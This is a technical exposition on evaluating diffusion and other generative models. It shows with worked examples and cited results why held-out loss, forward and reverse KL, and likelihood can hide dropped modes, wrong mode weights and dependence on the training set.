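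The bound covers the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, proved that matching the score is not enough to maximise the likelihood of the deterministic sampler. Their bound for that sampler also depends on the errors in the second and third derivatives of the log-density. A low loss therefore gives less information about the deterministic sampler, which evaluators use to compare two models.

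A more common difficulty is that the lowest achievable loss, like the entropy of P*, is unknown for photographs, so the held-out loss can only rank models.

### Mode weights barely change the score at low noise

Suppose that the true distribution is Example A with equal weights, and that a model reproduces both clouds perfectly but gives them weights of 95% and 5%. The forward KL is

½ log(0.5/0.95) + ½ log(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83 nats

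Now compare the scores on clean data. Along u, a mixture with weight w at +5 and 1 − w at −5 has the score

−x + 5 tanh(5x + c), with c = ½ log(w/(1 − w))

The score is almost exactly 5 − x near +5 and −5 − x near −5, whatever the mixture weights are. This is because a weight multiplies the density inside its cloud by a constant. Taking the logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, and taking the gradient removes it. The weights affect only where the score switches from one line to the other. The switch is at zero for equal weights and at −0.29 for the 95/5 model. Only about one true example in a million falls between those two points.

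The Fisher divergence is the average squared difference between two scores, taken over true data. Here it is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ under the convention that includes a factor of one half. It would be zero for a perfect model, so a test at this noise level could hardly distinguish the 95/5 model from the true distribution.

Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, call this problem "blindness", a term from earlier work. They plotted the Fisher divergence for modes at ±5 as the model's weight varied, and the curve was flat at zero. They also proved that if the modes lie on separate regions with zero density between them, the Fisher divergence is exactly zero for any choice of weights, so more data or numerical precision would not help.

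Their remedy mixes each distribution with a broad one that covers the gap, then compares the scores of the two mixtures. On four two-dimensional clouds with weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, this reduced the KL divergence of the trained model from 3.52 to 0.17. The model was energy-based, meaning it learns the density up to an unknown constant.

The Fisher divergence can also miss an invented mode. If P* is only the cloud at +5 and a model puts half its weight on a second cloud at −5, the forward KL is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the Fisher divergence on clean data is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ because almost no true data lie near the invented cloud. In Tyurin's *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Score Matching in Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), gradient descent on this divergence converged to a wrong distribution when fitting a two-component mixture to a single Gaussian. Averaging over the model's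 samples instead of the true data recovered the Gaussian almost perfectly.

### The noise levels at which the modes overlap

Adding noise restores the missing information. At noise level σ, each cloud has variance 1 + σ² along u, and the 95/5 model's switch lies at −0.29 × (1 + σ²). At σ = 3 the switch is at −2.9, and about 13% of the noisy data fall between −2.9 and zero. The Fisher divergence is then 0.056, almost 2,000 times its value on clean data.

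During generation, samples also divide between the clouds at these levels, and the side of the switch a sample is on largely determines which cloud it ends up in.

Using the equality of Song and colleagues, we can divide the 0.83 nats among the noise levels. The levels between σ₁ and σ₂ contribute the KL divergence between the two noisy distributions at σ₁ minus the divergence at σ₂. The table gives these contributions for the 95/5 model and for the single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as Example A and fills the gap between the clouds.

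| Noise level σ | 95/5 model (nats) | Gaussian with no gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| above 10 | 0.10 | less than 0.001 |
| Total | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The totals are similar, although one model has perfect clouds with badly wrong weights and the other, the Gaussian, puts 38% of its samples near the midpoint. Their profiles across noise levels are very different. Nearly all of the weight error is above σ = 1, and most of it is above σ = 3, whereas most of the Gaussian's error is below σ = 3.

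*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* explains how the scores of noised data can reveal the mixture weights, even though adding noise cannot create information about them. Clean samples already contain all the information about the weights, because anyone who can recognise the modes can count the samples in each. The scores at intermediate noise levels keep this information, which the score of the clean distribution loses.

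### How well training recovers the weights

The same paper defines a sensitivity index to measure how strongly the loss depends on the weight. For a true weight γ*, the index L is the smallest value of

loss(γ, γ*) / (γ − γ*)²

over all other weights γ, where the loss is the score error averaged over noise levels. It follows that the squared error in the weight is at most the loss divided by L. A large index therefore turns a small loss into a guarantee about the weights, while a small index leaves room for large errors.

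For two Gaussian clouds with unit variance and a standard noise schedule, the paper proves a lower bound on L that does not depend on the dimension. Numerically, L grows as the clouds move apart. A second theorem covers two-mode mixtures of any shape. It shows that, under conditions on how the scores vary with the mixture weight, an estimator that uses noisy measurements of the score at a well-chosen intermediate noise level outperforms every estimator that uses only the score of the clean distribution.

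*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a regression problem in which each response comes from one of two opposite lines, with unknown slopes and weights. If training integrates the loss over all noise levels, the estimated slopes and weights are asymptotically as accurate as those of maximum likelihood, provided the signal left at the highest noise level vanishes as the amount of data grows. At any fixed noise level, however, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights tends to zero as the lines separate.

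These theorems concern models with the right form and a few unknown parameters. A neural network has no parameter for the mode weights, and it can make different errors at different noise levels. The theorems show that the integrated loss contains enough information to find the mode weights, not that a network with an ordinary training error has found them.

The loss also measures only the network, so it misses errors from the sampler. In one experiment in the paper on mixture weights, the sampler used the exact scores of a ten-dimensional mixture with a weight of 0.6, so the excess error was zero. The sampler took 100 steps, with noise schedules chosen to pass quickly through the informative noise levels. As the sensitivity index fell, the weights in the samples became more biased and more variable, while the means and covariances of the modes stayed accurate.

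The same pattern appeared in the paper's experiment on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, where 40% of the digits were ones. The relative error in the share of ones was 1% under a standard schedule and 31%, or about 12 percentage points, under a schedule that cut the index by a factor of ten. The digits looked about equally good under both schedules. Fast samplers that skip steps could therefore change the mode weights without changing the held-out loss.

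OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, add a training loss that depends directly on the weights. The model predicts the noise level of each noisy example from its own estimates of the density at every level. In Example A, changing the weights from 50/50 to 95/5 makes the density at −5 ten times smaller on clean data but only 22% smaller at σ = 10, so the correct predictions change. They prove that the true densities are the only minimum of the combined loss. The method needs a model that outputs densities up to a constant, and most diffusion models don't output densities.

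### How the total buries the error

The total held-out loss is the sum of the excess error and the floor, and the floor is usually far larger. If we sum the loss over noise levels with the weighting from the KL bound, starting at σ = 0.01, the floor for Example A is about 4,600 nats. Almost all of it comes from the 999 directions unrelated to the modes. The 95/5 model adds 0.83 nats of excess error, or 0.018% of the floor.

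The weighting matters too. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the common diffusion losses have the form

∫ w(σ) E‖ẑ(y) − z‖² dσ/σ

where z is the added noise, ẑ is the network's estimate of it, and w is a weighting that differs between methods. With w = 1, this is the loss in the KL bound. Flow matching, a popular way to train image generators, has a weighting proportional to σ, so high noise counts for more. In Example A, the floor is then about 1,560 and the 95/5 model adds about 5.3, or 0.34%. The same model thus has a relative error almost 20 times as large, although nothing about it has changed. Totals from two papers are comparable only if both use the same weighting.

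Kingma and Gao also showed that when the weighting and end points are fixed, the exact total does not depend on the noise schedule. The schedule still affects the variance of an estimate of the total, because it determines how many random draws fall at each noise level.

Published likelihoods have the same problem, because authors divide them by the number of dimensions. Song and colleagues reported 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 21 nats for a whole image. If a model is perfect except that it gives one of two equally common modes a weight of one in a billion, its forward KL is 9.7 nats, or 0.0045 bits per dimension, which is less than half of that difference.

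Other errors can easily be larger than an error in the weights. A linear denoiser trained on 10,000 examples of a single round cloud in 1,000 dimensions has a forward KL of about 30 nats from sampling error alone, and one trained on 100,000 examples still has about 2.5. Changes of this size dominate the total as training continues or the data set grows, so an error of 0.83 nats in the weights could appear or disappear unnoticed.

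### The loss can fall while dependence on the training set grows

The held-out loss also doesn't fully measure how a model uses its training examples. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained 15 U-Nets on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces, reduced to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the load n/d was 1. At each checkpoint, they gave all the models the same noise and averaged the cosine distance between outputs over all pairs of models.

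Early in training, the distance between models fell and their samples improved. The distance reached its minimum well before the held-out loss did. Between these two points, the held-out loss kept falling while the models' samples grew apart, and some samples took on features of their nearest training images. At every checkpoint, the one-third rule for copies flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand on average.

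They also compared the denoisers themselves on noisy images. Before the turning point, two models disagreed as much on training images as on fresh ones. By the time the held-out loss was lowest, the amount of disagreement clearly differed between the two kinds of image. The curves varied substantially from run to run, so a single pair of models might not show the turning point clearly.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the test on artificial sequences whose exact denoiser they could compute. Each sequence has 16 symbols from an alphabet of six and comes from a random tree. One symbol at the root produces two, each of these produces two more, and so on for four layers. Symbols close together in the sequence are related through the lower layers, and the two halves of the sequence only through the top. They also obtained exact denoisers for coarser versions of the data by cutting the top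 layers out of the calculation.

With 12,000 training sequences, a transformer first approached the denoisers that use only short-range relations, then came closest to the one that lacks only the top layer. It kept moving towards the full exact denoiser after that, but two transformers trained on separate data began to differ. With 5,000 sequences, the transformers began to differ at a coarser level, and their disagreement grew for longer. With 70,000, they learnt nearly all the layers and the effect became negligible.

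Networks learn coarse structure before fine structure. The training data determine the coarse structure well, so models trained on different samples all learn the same thing. When training reaches finer detail that the data do not determine, each model fills it in from its own examples. This improves the models on average, because their shared error (bias) falls faster than their variance rises, but it also ties each model to its own examples.

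The loss on these sequences is a cross-entropy, and an exact identity shows what the held-out version leaves out. For a clean sequence x₀ (written as zeros and ones) and its noisy version x_t,

loss = −x̂·log m − (x₀ − x̂)·log m

where x̂ is the exact average of x₀ given x_t, and m is the network's prediction. For fresh data, the average of x₀ given x_t is x̂ by definition, so the second term averages to zero whatever the network predicts. On training data it does not, because the network can raise its confidence in the particular sequences it has seen. During the phase of growing disagreement, this term fell on the training set while the loss on fresh data was also falling.

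Garnier-Brun and colleagues confirmed the dependence with a generation test. They added noise to a sequence up to an intermediate level, let the model denoise it, and compared the result with the original. At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, the model recovered its training sequences noticeably more often than fresh ones. At the earlier checkpoint, where the samples were about as far from the training data as fair draws would be, there was no difference.

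The point where agreement peaks is not always the best place to stop training. At that point the transformers trained on 12,000 sequences were still missing much of the relation between the two halves, and their error against the exact denoiser later fell further. The earlier checkpoint may still be better for a developer who worries about leaking private images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested only moderately sized datasets and networks, so we don't know how wide this phase is in large commercial models.

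### The best kernel estimate follows a few training points

The same conflict arises without a neural network, in a kernel density estimate with Gaussian blobs of width h. This estimate is the distribution that a diffusion model would generate if it had learnt the exact scores of its training set and stopped sampling at noise level h. The only parameter to choose is h, and a natural way to choose it is by held-out likelihood, and so by forward KL.

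*Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) analyses this estimate when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. When the width h is large, many blobs contribute to the estimated density at a typical point. Below a critical width, nearly all of that density comes from the few nearest training examples. The paper proves that, for Gaussian data, the width with the smallest forward KL is always below the critical width.

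For one round cloud in 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 training examples, the theory gives a critical width of about 2.9 and a best width of 1.3. Simulations of this case agreed closely with the theory. Even at the best width, the estimate is poor: the forward KL is about 270 nats, and the samples have variance 2.7 in every direction instead of 1.

A sample from this estimate lies about 41 units from the training example at the centre of its blob. A fresh draw from P* is also about 41 units from its nearest training example, so that distance alone would not reveal the problem. Comparing it with the distance to the second-nearest example would reveal it, because the two distances are almost equal for a fresh draw but about 41 and 57 units for the sample. The sample's ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance, 0.7, is still far above the threshold of one third in the rule for copies, so the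 rule would not flag it.

This estimate would not miss a mode. Applied to Example A, it would put a blob on every training point, so each cloud would get probability in proportion to its share of the training data. But it would get almost everything else wrong, whereas a generator that drops a mode may get everything else right. A single forward KL value cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure.

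### When a lower loss goes with a lost factor

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the model with the lower held-out loss misses a factor that the other model learns. An autoencoder compresses each example to a short code and reconstructs it, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The autoencoder in this paper has a single hidden unit. For an example x, it computes wᵀx, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by the same vector w.

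As in the two-spike data of the previous section, one hidden factor adds variance along a direction u, and another acts along a direction v without changing the covariance. In the main example, the factor behind u is a standard Gaussian, and the factor behind v is positive when the first is large in absolute value and negative when it is small. The two factors are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, and the data have two humps along v.

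A linear autoencoder finds u, the leading direction of the covariance, and learns nothing about v. With enough data, autoencoders with ReLU and several other activation functions align partly with both directions. In a test of predicting the sign of each example's coordinate along v, the linear model did no better than chance and the nonlinear ones did clearly better.

But the linear model always has the lower loss. The nonlinear autoencoder can output only multiples of w, and the multiple closest to x is the projection of x onto the line through w. A linear autoencoder with w scaled to unit length outputs that projection, so no activation function can give a lower loss for the same w, on either training or held-out data. The loss was also misleading for choosing between two nonlinear models. ReLU had a higher held-out loss than the similar function ELU, but it did better on the test once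 there was enough data.

The result does not transfer directly to diffusion models, because the perfect denoiser has the lowest possible diffusion loss at every noise level, whereas the perfect description of the data does not minimise a reconstruction loss with one hidden unit. The example is relevant when comparing two restricted models that both fall short of the optimum, such as a pair in Example A. A model with two perfect clouds weighted 99% and 1% has a forward KL of 1.6 nats, while the Gaussian with no gap has 0.94 nats. The first model is therefore worse by total loss, although it includes both modes and the Gaussian includes neither.

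### Choosing a checkpoint level by level

Splitting the held-out loss into ranges of σ, as in the table above, recovers much of the information lost in the total. Since the floor is unknown, it is more useful to compare the losses of two checkpoints or two models at each noise level. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor, and also most of the random variation if both models denoise the same examples with the same noise.

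The range of noise levels to watch depends on the distance between modes. Two equal modes with centres 2a apart and standard deviation s merge at about σ = √(a² − s²), which is 4.9 for Example A. In that example, 82% of the error from the wrong mode weights comes from levels between 2 and 10. For real data, the distances between clusters of training examples give a rough idea of which levels to watch. If the loss rises at those levels while the total loss falls, the mode weights in the samples are worth checking. The rise doesn't prove that a mode is missing, because the coarse layout of an image also depends on these levels.

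Suppose that between two checkpoints of a model of Example A, better fine detail lowers the loss at noise levels below 1 by 5 nats, while the mode weights drift from 50/50 to 95/5. The total loss falls by about 4.2 nats, so a rule that saves the checkpoint with the lowest total would keep the later one, despite its wrong weights. Splitting the loss by noise level would show a rise of about 0.5 nats between σ = 3 and σ = 10.

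Measuring how much a model depends on its training set requires a second model. The evaluator can compute the agreement between the two models on the same grid of checkpoints and noise levels as the loss, and note where it starts to fall. Comparing the denoising error on training and held-out images at each noise level provides further evidence and needs only one model. If agreement peaks long before the loss reaches its minimum, the evaluator has two candidate checkpoints. The earlier one depends less on its training images, the later one is closer to P*, and the choice depends on how the model will be used. The evaluator also needs to test both with the sampler and number of steps that users will run, because the loss does not include errors introduced by the sampler.

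## Measuring the KL divergence to the true distribution

The held-out loss of a diffusion model bounds its forward KL divergence but does not give the exact value. An evaluator who knows P*, as in an artificial example, can calculate the KL divergence directly. How much the divergence reveals about missing modes depends on its direction and on whether the evaluator divides it by the dimension. When P* is unknown, it also depends on how accurately the evaluator can estimate the divergence from samples.

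### What a dropped mode costs in each direction

Take Example A with a rare cloud of weight ε = 0.05, and a model that learns the common cloud perfectly and drops the rare one. All the model's samples lie in the common cloud, where its density is 1/0.95 times the true density. The reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the samples:

KL(P̂‖P*) ≈ −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats

The forward KL averages over true data, and 5% of those come from the rare cloud. The model's only centre is 10 units away from them, so it makes them less probable than the rare cloud does by a factor whose logarithm averages 10²/2 = 50. The forward KL is therefore

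KL(P*‖P̂) ≈ 0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 (50 + log 0.05) ≈ 2.3 nats

If the clouds were 20 units apart instead of 10, the forward KL would be 9.8 nats and the reverse KL would still be 0.05. The forward KL depends on both how many examples the model loses and how improbable it makes them.

The forward KL is much smaller if the model gives the rare cloud even a little weight. Suppose that it produces the cloud at a hundredth of its true weight. The logarithm of the density ratio there is then log 100 ≈ 4.6 instead of about 47, and the forward KL falls to 0.18 nats. Yet 10,000 samples from the model include only about 5 from the rare cloud instead of 500.

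| Model of Example A, ε = 0.05 | Samples within 2.5 of the rare centre along u, per 10,000 (true value 494) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cloud at a tenth of its weight | 49 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Rare cloud at a hundredth of its weight | 5 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Rare cloud dropped | 0 | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| Single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance | 18 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

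Forward and reverse KL rank the last two models in opposite orders. The Gaussian has the lower forward KL because its wide tail reaches the rare cloud, although it puts about 15% of its samples in the gap, where P* has 0.1%. The model that drops the cloud has a far lower reverse KL. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed the same trade-off by fitting a round Gaussian to a mixture. The fit with the smallest forward KL spread over all the data and the space between, while fits that minimised two other distances concentrated on one mode.

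The reverse cost has a simple general form. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on training fast video generators to imitate slow ones, considers a mixture whose components do not overlap. If a model Q stays inside component j, which has weight π_j and distribution P_j, then

KL(Q‖P*) = KL(Q‖P_j) − log π_j

The reverse KL, −log π_j, grows with the total weight of the modes the model leaves out, so dropping half the mass of P* adds 0.69 nats. For a given missing weight, it doesn't depend on how many modes are lost or how far away they are. The paper's conclusion that reverse KL never penalises the absence of the other modes is therefore slightly too strong. So is the statement in *TMPO* (2026), on fine-tuning image generators, that a model can collapse to one mode without penalty.

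The forward KL also penalises invented samples only lightly. If a model puts a share s of its samples where P* has no probability and otherwise matches P*, its forward KL is −log(1 − s), or about 0.05 nats when s is 5%. This is why *Discrete Diffusion Playground* (2026), a benchmark with known two-dimensional targets, uses forward KL to detect dropped modes and reverse KL to detect invented samples.

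In some problems, such as sampling from a physical model, the evaluator knows the target density only up to a constant Z. The model's own samples then give the reverse KL minus log Z. A dropped mode of weight 5% raises this number by 0.05, exactly as if Z were 5% smaller, so the evaluator cannot detect the missing mode without knowing Z. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024) therefore recommends detecting lost modes with a quantity equal to the forward KL plus log Z. Estimating it requires samples from the target, which the evaluator often lacks.

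### How small the divergence must be

To find what a given forward KL guarantees, we can sort all points into those inside a mode and those outside it. Merging points in this way never increases a KL divergence. If the mode has weight ε in P* and weight w in the model, then

KL(P*‖P̂) ≥ ε log(ε/w) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − w))

Suppose the forward KL is 0.01 nats. By this formula, the model must give a mode of weight 5% at least half of its true weight, and a mode of weight 1% at least 16%. A mode of weight 0.1% could receive as little as about 1/60,000 of its true weight. *TMPO* uses a simpler guarantee, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the shortfall of any mode to the square root of half the forward KL. Here the limit is 0.07, so a mode of weight 5% could disappear without violating the inequality.

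A model with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats can completely miss modes with a total weight of up to 1%. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with larger modes. P* is a one-dimensional mixture of unit-variance Gaussians, with weight 0.9 at 0 and 0.05 each at +10 and −10. A single Gaussian that fits the middle mode has a total variation distance of at most 0.1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.16. The side modes make up 10% of P*, but only about one in a billion of the model's samples falls there.

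The KL in this example is the reverse one, with the model as the first argument. For a standard Gaussian, it is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats, or 0.15 bits, while the forward KL of the same model is about 4.6 nats. The example therefore shows that a model can lose modes and still have a small reverse KL or total variation distance, but not that it can have a small forward KL.

Zhong and colleagues instead define complete coverage as the model's density being at least ψ times the true density at every point, for some reasonably large constant ψ. Their algorithm trains several generators in turn. After each one, it doubles the weight of the training examples that the generator does not cover well enough, so that the next generator concentrates on them. Each sample from the final model comes from one of these generators, chosen at random. In their illustration, if each generator can come within 0.1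 in total variation of any data it trains on, some mixture of generators covers every point with ψ of at least 0.1.

Such coverage means the forward KL is at most log(1/ψ), or 2.3 nats at ψ = 0.1. The model that drops the rare cloud of Example A also has a forward KL of 2.3 nats, so this value is compatible with both complete coverage and a missing mode.

### Why the spike does not affect the KL divergence

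Maillard and Goldt prove that the KL divergence of their linear model does not depend on whether the model has recovered the spike. Their argument uses the fact that applying the same invertible map to two distributions leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged.

1. Each training example in Example B is a draw of pure Gaussian noise, stretched by the square root of the true covariance: x = Σ*^(1/2) z.
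2. The sample covariance is therefore Σ̂ = Σ*^(1/2) S Σ*^(1/2), where S is the sample covariance of the pure noise.
3. Undoing the stretch turns the true distribution into a standard Gaussian and the learnt one into a Gaussian with covariance S.
4. The strength β has disappeared, so the KL divergence is the same as for data with no spike.

This result holds exactly, for any n and d and in both directions of the KL divergence, when the model uses the sample covariance without shrinkage. It also holds for total variation. If the model adds σ²I to the covariance, the stretch no longer cancels exactly, and the result holds only to leading order in d.

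The KL divergence at γ = 10 is the same for β = 0.3 and β = 4, although two models' leading directions are unrelated at β = 0.3 and almost identical at β = 4. This is because KL measures the error in each direction relative to the true spread in that direction, and the linear model learns the variance along u well whether or not it stands out from the variance in other directions.

A model that ignores the spike altogether does pay for it. If the true variance along u is 5, for β = 4, and the learnt one is 1, the reverse KL is ½(1/5 − 1 + log 5) ≈ 0.40 nats and the forward KL is ½(5 − 1 − log 5) ≈ 1.2 nats. These costs are small next to ordinary estimation error. For the linear model at d = 1000 and γ = 10, Maillard and Goldt's formula for the reverse KL gives

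−(d/2) × (average of log λ) ≈ 26 nats

where λ runs over the learnt variances of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The forward KL is about 30 nats.

Losing the spike would raise the reverse KL from about 25.9 to 26.3 nats, the same increase as training on 1.5% fewer examples. The estimation error alone would fall to 0.4 nats, the size of that increase, only with about 620,000 examples. Dropping the 5% cloud in Example A adds one eighth as much to the reverse KL.

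### KL per dimension and agreement between models

Maillard and Goldt divide the reverse KL by the dimension and call the result 𝒟. They relate it to the convergence overlap q:

−½ log q ≤ 𝒟 ≤ 2 [1 + log(1 + 1/σ²)] (1 − q)

The lower bound follows from the concavity of the logarithm, because q is the square of the average of √λ and 𝒟 is minus the average of log √λ. Shrinkage rescales the λ in both. The upper bound comes from replacing the logarithm with a quadratic that lies below it over the whole range of learnt variances.

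The upper bound becomes infinite as σ goes to zero, and so does the divergence itself when n is below d. In that case an unshrunk model has no variance in some directions, so both its KL divergences are infinite even though q can be as high as 0.7. When n is above d, Maillard and Goldt give a version of the bound that stays finite without shrinkage. At γ = 10, where q ≈ 0.975, their lower and upper bounds on the total for 1,000 dimensions are 13 and 89 nats, and the exact value is 26. For large γ, 𝒟 is close to 1 − q.

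So q and the KL per dimension carry nearly the same information in this model. Dividing by the dimension also makes the distributions look closer than they are. At 0.026 nats per dimension, the total KL is large enough that someone who knew both densities could tell which distribution a single sample came from with an error rate below one in a thousand, so the total variation distance is above 0.99.

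Maillard and Goldt warn that two models with the same missing modes have a large KL divergence to the truth. This is correct for the forward KL but not for the reverse KL, which they calculate. If both models drop one of the two equal clouds in Example A, each has a forward KL of about 24 nats. The reverse KL is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or 0.0007 per dimension, far below the 0.026 per dimension caused by ordinary estimation error.

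### What samples can certify

These calculations use a known P*. Estimating a KL divergence from samples is much harder, even when one of the two distributions is fully known. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered an evaluator who knows P* exactly but has only N samples from the model, as with a GAN. They proved that if a method gives a lower bound on the forward KL that holds with 99% probability for any two distributions, then that bound is at most log N with probability at least 96%.

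The proof compares any model P̂ with a second model that samples from P̂ with probability 1 − 1/N and from P* with probability 1/N. The second model's density is at least P*/N everywhere, so its forward KL is at most log N. But with probability at least a quarter, all N of its samples come from P̂. A method that must not overstate the second model's divergence therefore cannot report more than log N for P̂ either.

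With 10,000 samples, the largest divergence one can certify this way is 9.2 nats. Certifying the 30 nats of the linear model at γ = 10 would take about 10¹³ samples.

For missing modes, the practical limit is often lower than log N. If 10,000 samples from a model of Example A include none from the 5% cloud, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the model gives this cloud a weight below 0.0003. The inequality for merged points then gives a lower bound of 0.21 nats on the forward KL, although the true value may be 2.3.

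The limit also affects neural estimators of KL, which train a network f to maximise

E[f(x)] over P* − log E[exp f(x)] over P̂

This quantity is never larger than the forward KL. Rare samples with a very large f can dominate the second average, and N samples from the model will usually miss them. McAllester and Stratos found an error in an earlier proof that a moderate number of samples gives reliable estimates. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for an evaluator who has samples from both distributions but knows neither distribution.

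The theorem applies to methods that must work for every pair of distributions, so assumptions about the distributions can remove the limit. For example, an evaluator who knows that the model is Gaussian can estimate its covariance from samples and calculate a KL of 30 nats with far fewer than 10¹³ of them.

Unlike GANs, many models give their density, so an evaluator can measure their likelihood on held-out data. Showing that the forward KL is small also requires a lower bound on the entropy of P*. McAllester and Stratos proved that bounds based on how often items repeat in a sample of size N cannot exceed about 2 log N plus a constant, because N different images could easily have come from a distribution with only a few times N² possible images.

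With 10,000 images, we can certify at most about 24 nats of entropy for the true distribution. The CIFAR-10 model of Song and colleagues has a cross-entropy of 2.83 bits per dimension, or about 6,000 nats per image. The forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so without further assumptions we cannot certify a forward KL much below 6,000 nats from such a sample, however good the model is.

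### Ranking models, and later estimators

Evaluators usually want to know only which of two models is better, and the unknown entropy cancels when they compare the two. But Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that no method can use a finite test set to reliably pick the model with the lower forward KL for every P*, even if it only has to be right up to a constant factor.

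The proof uses two models that assign the same probability to everything except two rare outcomes. One model gives the first outcome probability η and the second η e^(−M), and the other model swaps them. Suppose η is one in a million and M is ten million. If one of the models is the true distribution, the other has a forward KL of ηM = 10 nats. A test set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing neither outcome, in which case the two models get identical scores.

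A model made of Gaussian blobs of width 0.001 around its training points reaches a log ratio of ten million at points 10 units from any blob. In Example A, a model that drops a cloud has log ratios of around 50, so a mode rarer than one in 10,000 contributes less than 0.005 nats. The impossibility therefore matters most for models with extremely thin tails. The average over held-out data is a reasonable way to rank models with broad tails if the difference between their scores is large compared with its standard error.

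Aiyer and colleagues also examined a truncated measure, the coverage profile, which is the probability under P* that P*(x) is at least K times P̂(x). It limits the influence of any single rare point, but it jumps when the ratio P*(x)/P̂(x) crosses K. In Example A with K = 10, the profile is zero if the model gives the 5% cloud slightly more than a tenth of its true weight, and 0.05 if it gives slightly less. A finite test set is not enough to distinguish cases this close, so the coverage profile cannot be measured reliably either. It can be measured if no point of P* is too rare and no ratio is close to K.

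Other researchers estimate KL by training one score network on each distribution and adding up the squared differences between the two scores over all noise levels, using the identity behind the held-out loss bound. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proves, for discrete data such as text, that the error of this estimate grows only linearly with the errors of the networks and has no term exponential in the KL. However, the bound multiplies the network error by the sequence length and the vocabulary size, which is a factor of 50 million for 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

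This avoids the log N limit by assuming accurate scores, and *DIPHINE* (2026), which uses the same approach for continuous data, states that assumption. Testing a generative model this way is circular, because the estimate needs an accurate score for P*, which is what the model was trained to learn. If the model and the network that estimates this score both learnt from data without faces in profile, the estimated divergence can be close to zero while the true one is large.

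An older shortcut, the Parzen window estimate, uses only the model's samples. The evaluator places a Gaussian on each sample and measures the likelihood of test data under the result. Theis and colleagues warn against it. On handwritten digits, a simple model based on k-means clustering scored higher than samples from the true distribution, 313 nats against 243.

### A good likelihood with bad samples

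Theis and colleagues also showed that a model can have a high likelihood even if it mostly generates noise. A mixture that produces noise 99% of the time and a good model's samples 1% of the time has at least a hundredth of the good model's density at every point. Its average log-likelihood is therefore at most log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats lower than the good model's. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.002 bits per dimension, whereas Theis and colleagues report that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats per image.

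The same argument works with copies of training images in place of noise. The model then produces convincing pictures 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood again falls by no more than 4.61 nats. So the likelihood may not reveal whether a model's samples are good or whether it copies its training data.

The reverse KL easily detects the noise. In Example A, if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 2 in every direction, the 99% noise model has a reverse KL of about 800 nats. A model with 90% noise instead of 99% has a forward KL of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, the same as the model that drops the 5% cloud and otherwise samples perfectly.

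Likelihood becomes even less informative when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. If we add a coordinate that is always zero to Example A, a model with a narrow Gaussian in that coordinate gains log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats each time the Gaussian is made ten times narrower. One such gain is enough to offset the likelihood lost by dropping the 5% cloud. More generally, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe how, for any distribution on the surface, including one that lacks modes of P*, there are models that come ever closer to it while their likelihood grows without limit. They call this manifold overfitting.

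For images with whole-number pixel values, Theis and colleagues recommend adding uniform noise to the pixels before measuring the likelihood. The result then can't exceed the likelihood of a corresponding discrete model on the original images, so a model can no longer raise its likelihood without limit.

### When KL is the right measure

Forward KL is the natural measure for compression, because it equals the average number of extra nats per example when a code built for P̂ compresses data from P*. A code based on the model that drops the 5% cloud uses about 68 extra bits on each example from that cloud, or 3.3 extra bits per example averaged over all the data. If the model instead keeps the cloud at a hundredth of its weight, the code uses under 7 extra bits per rare example. For compression alone, this second model is nearly as good as a perfect one.

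The same tolerance suits tasks in which the user supplies part of the data. Theis and colleagues consider using the 99% noise model to fill in missing pixels and classify images. The visible pixels are so much more probable under the good component than under the noise that the good component almost entirely determines the model's answer. By the same reasoning, a model that gives a rare mode a hundredth of its true weight should still complete a picture from that mode correctly if the visible part clearly identifies the mode, but users who draw samples from scratch would see that mode 100 times too rarely.

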